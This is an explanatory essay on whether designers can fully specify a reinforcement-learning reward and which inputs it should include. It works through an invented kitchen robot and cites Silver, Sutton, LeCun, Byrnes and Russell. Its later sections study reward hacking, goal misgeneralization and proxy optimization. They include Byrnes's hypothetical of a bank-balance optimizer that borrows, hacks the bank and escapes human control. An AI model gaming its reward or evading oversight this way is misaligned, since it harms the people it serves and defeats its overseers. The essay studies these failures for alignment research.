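# Specifying a machine's reward function: whether designers can do it fully, and which inputs it should include

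## What a reward function is and what the dispute is about

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns, by trial and error, to raise a score called the reward. The reward function is the rule that calculates the reward from what happens or from what somebody measures. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) lists tasks that such systems have mastered, including backgammon, Go, chess, poker, several video games, handling a Rubik's cube and cooling data centres. AI companies also use reinforcement learning to train chatbots. People compare answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely.

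Nobody argues about the reward in chess. A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and the rules determine which one happened. Most of what people want done has no such rules, so somebody has to decide what to count, how to measure it and how much weight to give each thing. Researchers disagree about whether designers can finish that job before training starts. They also disagree about which inputs the reward function should include. Time and money are easy to measure. Taste, smell and the condition of a body are much harder, and people experience much of what they care about through them. The dispute is about the top-level reward, which stands for the system's overall purpose, and not about sub-goals the system picks up along the way, such as a chess program's habit of guarding its queen.

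### The parts of a learning system

The running example is an invented kitchen robot, and all the numbers about it are also invented. The robot cooks dinner for a household, which judges each dinner on speed, cost, appearance and flavour.

The state of the kitchen at any moment includes what is in the fridge, how hot the pan is, and how much salt has gone into the soup. The robot receives only a partial observation of this state, such as a camera image or a thermometer reading. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, distinguishes the world's hidden state from the partial and sometimes noisy view of it that the agent (the learner that makes the decisions) receives. His example is a picture of a door, which could match many different places, each requiring a different action. Similarly, two pots of soup can look the same when only one of them has salt in it. The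 standard simplified model, the Markov decision process, assumes that the observation reveals the whole state.

The robot then takes an action, such as turning down the heat. Its policy is the rule that picks an action in each situation. A reward follows, and the training procedure adjusts the policy so as to increase the reward over the whole run of steps ahead. The usual way to add up those later rewards is the discounted sum, or return:

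G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the current step, r₁ is the reward at the next step, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives rewards less weight the later they come.

Suppose dinner takes three steps and γ is 0.9. If the robot makes a stew, it scores −1 for the cost of the ingredients, −1 for the wait, and 10 when the household eats, for a return of −1 + (0.9 × −1) + (0.81 × 10) = 6.2. If it makes a sandwich, it scores 5 at once and nothing afterwards, for a return of 5, so the stew is better. If γ is 0.5 and the rewards stay the same, the stew's return falls to −1 − 0.5 + 2.5 = 1, while the sandwich's is still 5, so the sandwich is better. A designer who has fixed the reward at every step must therefore still choose how much the future counts, and that choice can change which meal the robot should make.

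Murphy gives two reasons for discounting future rewards. Discounting keeps the sum finite when a task has no end, provided that γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, and it favours reaching a goal sooner. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17.

The value function is the machine's learned estimate of the return still to come from a given state. Once the robot has bought the ingredients for the stew, the next reward is −1, for the wait, but the value of its state is −1 + (0.9 × 10) = 8. The reward can therefore be negative when the value is positive, and the machine does well by following value. The designers supply the reward function, but the machine has to learn the values from experience.

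### What it senses, what its reward reads, what it ends up wanting

People often run these together, and much confusion about taste and smell comes from doing so.

An observation is something the machine can use to decide what to do. A reward input is a quantity that the reward function uses to compute the reward. The kitchen robot might use an odour sensor to notice that the onions are starting to burn, even though its reward doesn't depend on smell. A reward input can also be something the robot can't observe. For example, the household might enter a flavour score after the meal for the training procedure to use, even though the robot has no flavour sensor. Whether a machine should be able to smell is therefore a separate question from whether its reward should depend on smell.

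The goal that the machine ends up with is also distinct from the reward function. In Murphy's notation, the policy chooses an action from the agent's internal state, which the agent builds from past observations and actions. The learning algorithm uses the reward to update the policy's parameters. Engineers could disconnect the reward after training and the robot would go on cooking, pursuing whatever goal training had built into the policy. ("Wanting" is shorthand here for having the goal that best predicts what the machine does, and implies nothing about feelings.) If glossy dishes always tasted good during training, a policy that aims at gloss would have earned the same reward as one that aims at flavour. The two policies would behave differently only later, when a dish could be glossy but inedible. Researchers call this problem goal misgeneralization.

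### Where the number comes from

In the simplest case, a program can compute the reward, which suits tasks where software can check the result. Silver and Sutton describe how AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics, started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by interacting with a formal proving system.

A sensor can supply the raw quantity. Silver and Sutton suggest resting heart rate, sleep duration and activity levels for a health assistant; carbon dioxide measurements for a system that works on global warming; and tensile strength from a simulator for a system that looks for stronger materials. They call signals that arise from the environment "grounded rewards".

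People can give the score themselves, but it matters whether they do so before or after the result. An expert who reads a cake recipe and marks it is guessing how the cake will turn out. Someone who eats the cake and says whether it was tasty is reporting a consequence, and Silver and Sutton count that report as grounded even though it comes from a human. They object to the expert's mark because it keeps the machine from discovering a better recipe that the expert fails to appreciate. Diners' reports also allow the reward to include flavour without the machine having to taste anything.

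Another model can also do the scoring. Murphy describes MineDojo, a simulator based on the video game Minecraft, whose builders wanted an agent to follow instructions such as shearing a sheep for its wool. They had no access to the game's underlying state, and a single frame of video may not show whether the sheep has been shorn. So they trained a model on a large collection of videos paired with text, and it scores the last several frames against the written goal. Many chatbots learn from both human and machine scoring. People's judgements train a reward model, which then scores far more answers than people could.

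It is not always clear whether the reward is computed inside the machine or outside it. One of Murphy's diagrams has the agent compute its own reward by comparing its internal state with its goal, while his formal definition has the environment send the reward. The reward is usually treated as external wherever the hardware is located, because a learner that could set its own reward at will would have no task left.

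The kitchen robot would need several of these methods at once. A clock gives the minutes, receipts give the cost, a model trained on photographs might rate appearance, and the diners rate flavour. To get from four readings to one reward, the designers could write

R = −0.1 × minutes − 0.5 × euros + appearance + 2 × flavour

with appearance and flavour on a scale of 0 to 10. Under this rule one point of flavour is worth twenty minutes of waiting. Very few households have ever settled such an exchange rate, and the formula needs one whether they have or not. It also leaves out everything nobody thought to list. A dinner that sets off a guest's nut allergy loses no points unless the guest marks down the flavour.

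### Hadsell's question and Silver's answer

The best-known version of the dispute comes from a 2021 paper by Silver, Singh, Precup and colleagues. *Reward is Enough* proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximization of reward. For example, a squirrel that only minimizes its hunger must still recognize good nuts, remember where it buried them and bluff its rivals. The paper's own kitchen robot, rewarded only for a clean kitchen, must tell dirty utensils from clean ones, predict messes from conversation and persuade small children to make less mess. According to a footnote, the cleanliness score might come from occasional inspection by a person.

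In February 2022, DeepMind's podcast discussed the idea in *The road to AGI* (2022), an episode about how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the range of a human mind. According to a listener's transcript, *DeepMind: The Podcast* (2022), Raia Hadsell, then the company's director of robotics, said her usual question was "where do we get that reward from". She said that rewards are hard to design, and that she found it hard to imagine a single one so all-consuming that it would drive a machine to learn everything else.

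The presenter, Hannah Fry, put the question to Silver, who thought it was slightly the wrong one to ask. "Maybe we can put almost any reward into the system", he said, and if the environment is complex enough, maximizing that reward will lead to amazing things. He was content with a future in which some AIs control satellites, others sail boats and others win at chess, each developing the abilities its own target requires. He also called the larger claim a hypothesis and said he could not guarantee that there are learning algorithms powerful enough to make it true.

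Hadsell raised two difficulties, and Silver's reply deals with one of them. She doubted that any one reward could drive a machine to learn everything, and he answered that nearly any reward could in a rich enough world. Even if he is right, her other point, that rewards are hard to design, still matters to anyone who cares what the machine does with its intelligence. If almost any reward produces intelligence, a badly chosen one does too, and the machine cooking for the household with the nut allergy could be very capable and still serve nuts.

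Silver later moved towards this point. In a 2025 episode, which *DeepMind: The Podcast* also excerpts, Fry asked him about a system that learns to minimize its user's resting heart rate, which could mean reducing it to zero. Silver replied that the user's goal should take priority, and that the system should learn which measurements serve it and change the mix when the user reports discomfort. He added, "I don't want to claim that we have the answers."

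### Free to choose, able to finish

The original question should therefore be split into whether designers may choose the reward freely and whether they can choose it completely, so that it captures what they want.

Mathematically, any rule that produces a number from the available inputs can serve as a reward function. The formula for the return applies equally well whether the machine is rewarded for stews, sandwiches or paperclips. Any restriction would have to come from outside the mathematics, for example from a theory that a machine with no needs of its own cannot have real purposes.

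The second is about whether the rule matches what the designers want. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series of policy briefs from a research centre at Georgetown University, uses "specification" to mean conveying to a machine learning system exactly what its designers want it to do. It is fairly easy to write a precise description of a task like picking out the tiles that contain a traffic light, but for many other tasks the designers' intentions are difficult to express mathematically. Silver and Sutton make a similar distinction to explain why the game-playing systems did not carry over to ordinary life. Games and simulators are closed problems with one precisely defined reward, whereas reality has open-ended problems and multiple "seemingly ill-defined rewards".

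Designers can be free to choose any reward function and still write an incomplete one. A chess programmer has that freedom and can specify the reward completely, but the owner of the kitchen robot, who is equally free, may still leave out the allergy. In much of the debate, one side defends designers' freedom while the other disputes that their reward functions are complete.

The dispute now has financial stakes. Silver has left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a bet on reinforcement learning over language models built on human knowledge, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, reported that the company was valued at $5 billion by September 2026. Byrnes (2025) recently objected, in *The Era of Experience Has an Unsolved Technical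 Alignment Problem*, that Silver and Sutton's proposal leaves a technical alignment problem unsolved.

The literature contains four views. The first is that designers are free to choose the reward, and that a single number summed over time can express any goal they might have, a claim called the reward hypothesis. The second is that any objective people write down will leave out something they care about, and that a strong enough optimizer will find the gap. The third is that the written reward should not be treated as final, and that designers should build machines that stay uncertain about what people want and keep accepting correction. The fourth bases reward on a body's needs, such as keeping energy and temperature within the bounds a machine requires to go on working.

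## The view that designers choose the reward

The argument that designers are free to choose the reward usually begins with the reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward in 2004. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of ...".

A scalar is a single number. The cumulative sum is the total reward over time, which is what made the stew worth waiting for. "Expected value" means the average over possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is.

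Suppose the kitchen robot can make an omelette that always scores 6, or a soufflé that scores 12 when it rises and 2 when it collapses, with even chances. The soufflé averages 7, so the robot should make the soufflé. A household that dreads collapsed soufflés can score them −4 instead of 2, which lowers the average to 4, so the robot should make the omelette. *Reward is Enough* argues more generally that a single reward can represent caution about risk, trade-offs over time and weighted mixtures of objectives. When somebody objects that a goal is too subtle for a number, defenders of the hypothesis can often answer by adjusting the scores to reflect that goal.

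Researchers disagree about how widely that answer applies. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out to specify the conditions that goals must meet for the reward hypothesis to hold. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the hypothesis among three assumptions that the field should relax.

Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* reports on a 2023 discussion in which Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas distinguished reward in this sense from feelings such as pleasure and pain, although they disagreed about exactly how reward relates to them. An athlete, for example, may put up with pain in training because of what it will bring later. Sutton and Haas also observed that people don't choose their motivations, so someone who likes pizza can't simply decide to dislike it. A designer can change a robot's reward by editing one line of code.

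### A simple reward in a rich world

The reward hypothesis is about which goals a reward can express. *Reward is Enough* makes a different claim, about the abilities a machine picks up while it pursues any one of those goals, and a footnote in the paper warns readers not to confuse the two. Silver and his co-authors claim that abilities nobody rewarded will appear because the machine needs them to reach its goal. This is a much stronger claim than saying that a machine can learn to recognize objects if it is rewarded for recognizing them.

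The paper's squirrel wants only to stop being hungry. But nuts come in different shapes and sizes, they sit on branches or under soil, the weather changes, and the squirrel gets old or injured. A squirrel that keeps itself fed through all of that must have perception, memory and planning. This part of the argument is close to a truism. The other part is a conjecture that a machine which learns by trial and error, in a world about as complicated as the squirrel's, will in practice get good enough at raising its reward to need those abilities too. The paper doesn't guarantee how quickly that would happen, and it concedes that someone could construct artificial environments in which learning fails.

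The best evidence in the paper is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games. Earlier researchers on Go had worked separately on openings, shape, tactics and endgames, and had trouble combining them. AlphaZero got a reward of 0 until the last move of a game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. From that reward alone it learned new opening sequences, used surprising shapes and played safe when it was ahead. In chess, the same method produced different skills, such as keeping the king safe. This is good evidence that a very simple reward can lead to a wide range of abilities, but it comes from board games, and the paper acknowledges that its examples are far narrower than anything an animal faces.

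If intelligence comes mostly from the demands of the environment, the choice of reward matters less for producing it. "Reward is enough" suggests that a squirrel could equally well maximize its survival time or its number of offspring, and a kitchen robot could maximize a healthy-eating index, good reviews from its user or even the user's "gastronomic endorphins". Each of these rewards would call for abilities such as perception and movement. The most extreme example is a machine that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects. To do this very well, it might have to learn about tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help, quarry and shape new pebbles, and found a pebble-collecting corporation.

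On this account, reproductive success is only one possible reward signal. It happened to drive the evolution of animals, but engineers can pick others. The reward doesn't need to come from a body either, because the paper counts everything outside the decision-maker as part of the environment, including its own body if it has one. A squirrel's hunger therefore reaches its decision-making system from outside, much as a game's score reaches AlphaZero. A machine without a stomach has a different reward, but it still has everything the theory requires.

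### Leaving out the old brain

The neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins reached a similar position by thinking about brains. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Jeff Hawkins*, he defined intelligence as the ability to learn a model of the world. He gave the example of a water bottle he had never handled before. He knew roughly how the cap would turn and what noise it would make, and if the bottle had felt hot, he would have been surprised and corrected his model. He places this ability in the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, which he told the interviewer Guy Kawasaki makes up about 70 percent of the human brain's volume.

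In *A Thousand Brains*, Hawkins contrasts the neocortex, or "new brain", with the "old brain", his name for the rest. He compares the neocortex to a map, which people can use to do good or harm but which has no goals of its own. In his example, the older areas produce hunger, and the neocortex recalls two places that had food before, one along a river and one across a field where tigers live. The neocortex has no preference between them, but the older areas react to the thought of tigers and rule out the field.

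If brains work that way, engineers can copy the part that models the world and leave out the drives. According to Shortform, a publisher of book summaries, Hawkins proposes dropping hunger, fear and the drive to reproduce, but keeping some replacement for the old brain's low-level functions, such as movement and reflexes. He also wants the machine to have a variety of sensors and some physical or virtual presence, because he thinks people learn their models by moving around and touching things. A designer who follows him could give the kitchen robot a smell sensor to improve its model of the kitchen, without making its reward depend on smell.

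The anatomy behind this is shaky. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains produce motivation, discusses it in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, a chapter of an online series that he revised in January 2026. He points out that the earliest vertebrates already had precursors of the supposedly new parts half a billion years ago. He thinks part of the idea is still useful, but he divides the brain by function instead of by age. He argues that more than 90 percent of the human brain by volume learns from scratch, while genes specify the job of the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. One job of this smaller part is to send reward signals to the larger one.

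Byrnes agrees with Hawkins that learning and motivation are separable, but he doesn't find this as reassuring as Hawkins does. Hawkins himself wants to send robots to Mars to build things, not lie in the sun all day, so somebody will have to give them motivations. As Byrnes writes, "A cortex by itself was never the plan!" A model of the world may be harmless by itself, but we can infer very little from that about a machine that also has goals.

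### LeCun's hard-wired costs

Yann LeCun, who was at Meta when he published his design in 2022, describes the part that supplies the motivation. He uses costs, which the machine tries to keep low, instead of rewards, which it tries to keep high, but the mathematics is the same with the sign changed. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, a two-part cost module produces a single number for the machine's predicted discomfort. The intrinsic cost, which corresponds to the reward function, measures immediate discomfort and never changes. The critic, which corresponds to the value function, learns to predict the future intrinsic cost.

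LeCun's list of intrinsic costs for a robot includes excessive force on the body, dangerous heat, chemicals or electricity, high power consumption and a low battery. He calls these the counterparts of pain, hunger and instinctive fear. Designers can also add costs for a particular job, such as one that pushes a legged robot to stand up and walk, or for breaking a built-in rule of behaviour. In the kitchen, the intrinsic cost would rise when the gripper got too hot, and the critic would learn that reaching across a lit burner usually causes this.

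Wollowski (2024), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, slides summarizing LeCun's paper of the same name, quotes his aim of building machines "driven by intrinsic objectives" instead of by external rewards. Designers still choose the machine's purpose under this approach, because they write the cost that the machine computes internally. LeCun (2022), in slides for a colloquium, calls the contents of the module that computes this cost "Hard-wired drives and behaviors".

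He makes the intrinsic cost unchangeable so that the machine can't learn more convenient drives and drift towards bad behaviour. This is a sensible precaution if the designers got the cost right, but it also keeps any mistake they made in place.

Hawkins would therefore leave hunger out, while LeCun would include a version of it as a low-battery cost. Both treat this as an engineering decision. Neither shares the view, sometimes argued by people who would base reward on a body's needs, that a machine must have hunger to have real purposes.

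### Byrnes's three classes of drive

Byrnes sorts the innate drives that a reward function could contain into three classes. By "innate drives" he means whatever the machine finds motivating before it has learned anything.

His Category A contains the drives that a machine needs to become intelligent. Curiosity is his main candidate. A machine that already knows a lot will look for new information because doing so helps with its other goals, but a beginner doesn't know that, so it needs a built-in drive. He thinks designers could probably switch curiosity off later. He also suspects that machines need a drive to attend to people and language, since a purely curious machine might spend all its time finding patterns in clouds.

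If Byrnes is right, designers are somewhat less free to choose the reward, because a reward for pebbles and nothing else might produce a machine that never gets good at finding pebbles. *Reward is Enough* is compatible with this, since it allows a machine's internal reward to differ from the designers' goal as long as the reward serves that goal. But "almost any reward" would then mean almost any reward plus a few drives that get learning started.

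Category B is everything else that people are born with, including hunger, pain, disgust, a sense of beauty, and the social instincts behind guilt, loyalty and sympathy. Byrnes argues that intelligence doesn't require them, because people with very different social drives all have general intelligence. He has known people he describes as high-functioning sociopaths, who understood science and other people well and could carry out elaborate plans. He also mentions people with autism, people with schizophrenia, and a patient without an amygdala who has almost no negative social emotions.

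These cases show that intelligence doesn't depend on one particular set of social drives. They are weaker evidence for Byrnes's further view that no social instinct is essential, because everyone on his list has some. He says himself that the sociopaths were more interested in manipulating people than toys. Nobody has observed a human mind that grew up without any social drives, so it is unknown whether one could become intelligent.

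Category C is anything else that a programmer might invent. A programmer could give a machine a basic drive to design better solar cells, predict share prices or increase the balance of a certain bank account, though no animal has ever had a drive like these. Byrnes is as firm on this point as anyone who defends free choice, writing that programmers "can put whatever they want into the reward function".

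*We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) gives a thought experiment in which changing a tiny part of a program produces an expert at the opposite task. If a system like AlphaZero gets +1 for winning at Reversi and −1 for losing, it will get better and better at winning. Swapping the two numbers will make it get better and better at losing, which is a different game called Anti-Reversi. Losing also takes skill when the opponent is trying to lose too. The example describes what such algorithms do, and a different result would be surprising.

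Silver's side uses AlphaZero to show that a simple reward can produce great skill. Byrnes uses the same kind of system to show that the machine will become skilled at whatever is rewarded, since swapping the reward values for winning and losing would train it to lose. He accepts that designers are free to choose the reward, but when he asks which reward function would be right for a very capable machine, he answers, "No one knows."

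The obvious candidate is a drive to do whatever the human supervisor wants. Byrnes lists it under Category C, with a note that nobody knows how to implement it. A program can't look up what a supervisor wants the way it can read a bank balance. Byrnes would also like to use the drives behind human kindness, from Category B. Those drives already exist in people, but nobody understands how the brain produces them well enough to write the code.

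### From any reward to the right reward

The reward hypothesis implies that there is a reward function for any goal that people might have. *Reward is Enough* argues that a strong enough learner in a rich enough world will become intelligent under almost any reward function. If both are right, it may seem that designers can build an intelligent machine that does what they want.

That doesn't follow. Even if a suitable reward function exists, the designers still have to find it among all the others they could write. The missing premise is that they can do this, and can do it well enough that they would still be happy with the result when a very capable machine pushes the reward as high as it will go. (They would also need training to produce a machine that pursues the reward they wrote, which goal misgeneralization can prevent.)

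The argument for intelligence does not help to establish the premise, since a bad reward can produce intelligence too. The kitchen robot's formula subtracts half a point for every euro spent. A dinner that takes 30 minutes, costs €10 and gets 7 for appearance and 8 for flavour scores −3 − 5 + 7 + 16 = 15. The same dinner made with ingredients costing €60 scores −10. If a programmer mistakenly types a plus sign in front of the euros, the cheap dinner scores 25 and the expensive one scores 50. The robot will then learn the layout of every shop in town, compare prices and plan menus days ahead in order to spend as much as possible. Designers who measured only its abilities would find nothing wrong.

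The household would notice the problem from its bills, and somebody would fix the sign. Mistakes are much harder to catch when the reward gives good results at first. Byrnes illustrates this with a system built to increase the balance of a bank account. He says almost any machine-learning researcher would put the balance in the reward function. He expects that to work well for a while, until the system becomes competent enough to find other ways to raise the balance, such as borrowing money or breaking into the bank's website.

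He also predicts that such a machine would plausibly try to escape human control and kill everyone. This prediction depends on further assumptions about how capable the machine becomes and what it can reach. The smaller claim depends on much less, because a loan raises an account's balance, and a reward function that reads only the balance gives a loan the same reward as a profit of the same size.

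Silver and his co-authors don't make the faulty inference themselves. When they write that intelligence may be robust to the choice of reward, they are answering people who think that only a carefully built reward could produce intelligence. Their paper also begins to answer the harder question by suggesting that rewards can come from human feedback, including for "seemingly fuzzy goals" where people know what they want only when they see it. This is reasonable, and the kitchen robot's flavour score already works that way, but it means the designers no longer complete the reward in advance. They would specify who does the scoring and leave the diners to decide what scores well as they went along.

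### Narrow machines with narrow goals

Defenders of the view that designers choose the reward can reply that nobody needs a reward function for everything people care about. Silver imagines a future in which one AI controls satellites and another sails boats, and each needs only a reward that suits its job. Hawkins similarly argues that a machine won't take over the world by accident. It would have to accept its first order and ignore every later one, and he sees no reason why anybody would design it that way. It would also have to gain control of most of the world's communications, production and transport. He expects designers to build in safety features, like the one that makes his car brake for an obstacle even when his foot is on the accelerator.

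The reply is convincing for many machines. A Go program has a complete reward and can do nothing except place stones. The reward for a system that steers a sailing boat is a little harder to specify, because somebody has to decide how much risk to the crew is acceptable for a given gain in speed. But the list of things to get right is short, and a sailor could check it.

But a narrow goal doesn't keep a machine's behavior narrow. *Reward is Enough* describes a machine rewarded for collecting round pebbles that ends up persuading people, quarrying stone and running a company. The paper offers this example as evidence that a simple reward can lead to general intelligence, but someone who wanted only a few pebbles might not want the machine to do any of those other things.

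So defenders can't rely on a modest goal to limit a generally intelligent machine. If a machine stays narrow because its world is narrow, as with Go, its reward can be complete, but it won't develop general intelligence in the way the paper describes. If its world is rich, it may well become general, and then the modest wording of its goal no longer limits what it does. The sailing system is safe because it controls only a rudder and some sails, and its goal has little to do with that safety.

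Defenders could accept this and limit what each machine can reach, as Hawkins's second point suggests. Such limits would be a safeguard even if the reward were imperfect. But the broader the job, the more they would interfere with it. A machine that runs a company needs to send messages, spend money and deal with people, so designers can't make up for a poor reward by taking those abilities away.

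## The view that any written objective leaves something out

A more careful household might have remembered to tell the kitchen robot about the nut allergy, but some researchers think care only helps up to a point. In their view, people want too many things to list them all, and a machine very good at raising its score will eventually trade away something that isn't on the list for a little more of something that is.

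This view holds that people can't list everything they want an objective to include, and that optimizing the incomplete objective leads to a large loss. Most of the theorems are about the second claim. The first is harder to prove, and some of the best support for it comes from economists and lawyers who study contracts.

### From war games to fragile values

The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) made an early version of the argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in the journal *Science*. The LessWrong post *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* quotes his warning that the rules for winning a war game played by a machine might not match what a country actually wants. The machine could then win "a nominal victory on points" and sacrifice everything the country cares about, including its survival. Wiener also retold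 the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who makes a broom carry water while his master is away and is about to drown when the master comes back.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, argued in 2009 that omissions much smaller than a war game's failure to consider national survival could be just as bad. His essay *Value is Fragile* claims that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality reliably and in detail.

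A standard illustration is a species that shares nearly all human values but hardly ever gets bored. It might spend most of its resources replaying one ideal experience forever, with slightly different colours each time. Most people would think that future nearly worthless, even though only one value was missing. Supporters of the thesis compare this to dialling a phone number, where getting nine digits out of ten right doesn't reach somebody 90 percent similar to the person you wanted.

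It's unclear how many human values work like digits, where one error can ruin the whole result. Overlooking a guest's nut allergy can make an otherwise perfect dinner fatal, but a soup with slightly too little salt is still decent. The boredom example also depends on a species that has enormous power and uses nearly all of it on one thing. So the thesis is most plausible for very strong optimizers, and it needs an explanation of why they would push an omitted value so far.

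### Russell's unmentioned variables

In *Of myths and moonshine*, a contribution to the website Edge.org, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) considered a system that optimizes a function of many variables when its objective depends on only some of them. He wrote that it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may hate the result. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

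This is because the machine loses no points for changing a variable that its formula omits. Under the kitchen robot's first formula, each euro spent subtracts half a point. If peanut oil is one cent cheaper than sunflower oil, the robot gains 0.005 points by switching. A person would see that the saving is trivial and the switch could be deadly, but the formula has no term for the allergy.

Russell wrote that this happens "often", and two forum posts dispute how often. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* accepts that his claim is probably true when a machine pushes the listed variables to values that would never occur naturally, but it might not be true if those variables only need to reach plausible values. There are thousands of ways to cook an ordinary dinner, and most of them don't affect the rest of the house. This is a good reply for modest goals, but designers can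 accidentally make such a goal extreme. For example, a robot that must be as certain as possible of serving dinner at seven always has a reason to buy another spare oven.

*AGI is likely to be cautious* objects that a machine is likely to choose extreme values only if it knows its environment perfectly, and no real machine does. Uncertainty about the world would probably make the robot avoid strange recipes, but only because they might score badly. It would give the robot no reason to drop a familiar recipe that scores well and contains peanuts.

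### A model in which the loss has no limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when an omission leads to an unlimited loss. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The attributes draw on shared resources, so they cannot all be high at once. The person gives a robot a proxy reward that depends on only some of the attributes. The robot then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as possible.

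Suppose the kitchen robot has 16 units of effort to divide among speed, thrift, appearance and flavour. In place of the earlier formula, let the household's true value be the sum of the natural logarithms of the four amounts:

V = ln(speed) + ln(thrift) + ln(appearance) + ln(flavour)

Because of the logarithm, each extra unit put into an attribute is worth less than the one before. The proxy is the same sum without the flavour term.

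| Speed, thrift and appearance | Flavour | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 each | 4 | 4.16 | 5.55 |
| 5 each | 1 | 4.83 | 4.83 |
| 5.3 each | 0.1 | 5.00 | 2.70 |
| 5.333 each | 0.001 | 5.02 | −1.89 |

The proxy rises at every step while the true value falls. The last step is the most lopsided, since the robot gains 0.02 on the proxy and the household loses 4.59. The proxy cannot exceed about 5.02 because there are only 16 units to spend, but the true value has no lower limit, since the logarithm of flavour goes to minus infinity as flavour approaches zero.

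Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this happens under fairly general conditions. For any level of utility, however low, a robot that fully optimizes the proxy will end up at or below that level if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for any optimization method and any list of attributes, provided that the proxy rises with each attribute on the list.

The theorem assumes that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (Mathematically, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states with at least that much utility must be compact, meaning closed and bounded.) The kitchen meets this assumption if each attribute is the logarithm of the effort spent on it.

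The household could easily miss the problem at first. Suppose the old cook was slow, expensive and untidy but made delicious food, giving a split of 2, 2, 2 and 10. The true value was 4.38 and the proxy 2.08. As the robot moves towards an even split, both numbers rise, so the household has reason to be pleased. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern in a simulated recommender system whose designers cared about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. When the proxy included only revenue and engagement quality, total utility rose, levelled off and then fell quickly. Every pair of attributes they tried as the proxy ended in a loss.

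### The assumptions that do the work

The theorem assumes that the attributes compete for resources. If better flavour took no extra time or money, the robot would gain nothing by reducing it.

Another reason the household loses is that plenty of one thing can't make up for the absence of another. If the true value were simply the sum of the four amounts, the robot would still move all its effort out of flavour, but the total would stay at 16 and the household would lose nothing. With logarithms, when flavour is down to 0.1, a little extra effort adds about fifty times as much value there as anywhere else. Many real values look more like the logarithms, since nobody would accept an inedible dinner just because it was very quick.

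The unlimited loss also requires an attribute that can fall almost without limit. If something prevents flavour from dropping below 3 units, the robot will settle at 4.33, 4.33, 4.33 and 3. The true value is then 5.50 instead of 5.55, a difference hardly anyone would notice. This makes the reply that a bounded task is safe more precise, since limiting what the machine can affect also limits how far the attributes its designers forgot can fall.

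Leaving a value out is also much worse than putting an unwanted one in. The post *On the fragility of values* considers a machine that maximizes what people value plus some unrelated goal. It argues that the result will be good as long as satisfying human values takes little away from the other goal. So values may be fairly robust once they are fully specified, and the fragile part is writing the definition. Suppose a programmer gives the robot all four attributes and mistakenly adds a fifth, shiny pans, scored in the same way. The robot's best split is then 3.2 units for each attribute, and the true value is 4.65. The household loses only 0.9, whereas leaving out flavour could reduce the true value by any amount.

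A commenter on the post replied that people can get plenty of something nobody is maximizing. The modern economy produces a great deal of carbon dioxide without aiming to, and browning meat to make it look good also improves its taste. This is a real gap in the informal argument, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model avoids it by assuming that an omitted attribute only ever uses up resources. But a lucky by-product lasts only as long as the action that produces it remains the easiest way to raise the score, and a robot scored on the meat's appearance might find that varnish looks better than browning.

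### Proxies that never lead the wrong way

Designers might hope for a proxy that is simpler than the true reward but never ranks two policies in the opposite order. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when such a proxy exists. They call two reward functions hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected return under one function and lower it under the other, and unhackable otherwise.

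Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable because a higher score never means a worse result for the owner, though the robot may skip the kitchen. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it gives a higher score for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the latter. A proxy can also be hackable because it ignores differences in importance. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy of 1 point per room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable because it gives a higher score for cleaning the attic and bedroom, which are worth 2.5 together, than for cleaning the kitchen alone.

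These examples assume that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Skalse and colleagues proved that the hope fails if the policies include all those that choose actions at random. In that case, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is constant, so that every policy scores the same, or if both rank all policies in the same order. The paper's abstract mentions only the constant case. Neither case is much use to designers, because a constant reward gives the robot nothing to learn from and a proxy with the same ranking as the true reward isn't a simplification.

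A proxy reward can rank outcomes in the same order as the true reward and still favor worse behavior. Suppose a stew is truly worth 10, an omelette 6 and plain toast 0, while the proxy scores them 10, 9 and 0. A robot that makes stew four times out of five and toast the rest of the time averages 8 on both measures. If it switches to making only omelettes, the proxy score rises to 9 but the true value falls to 6.

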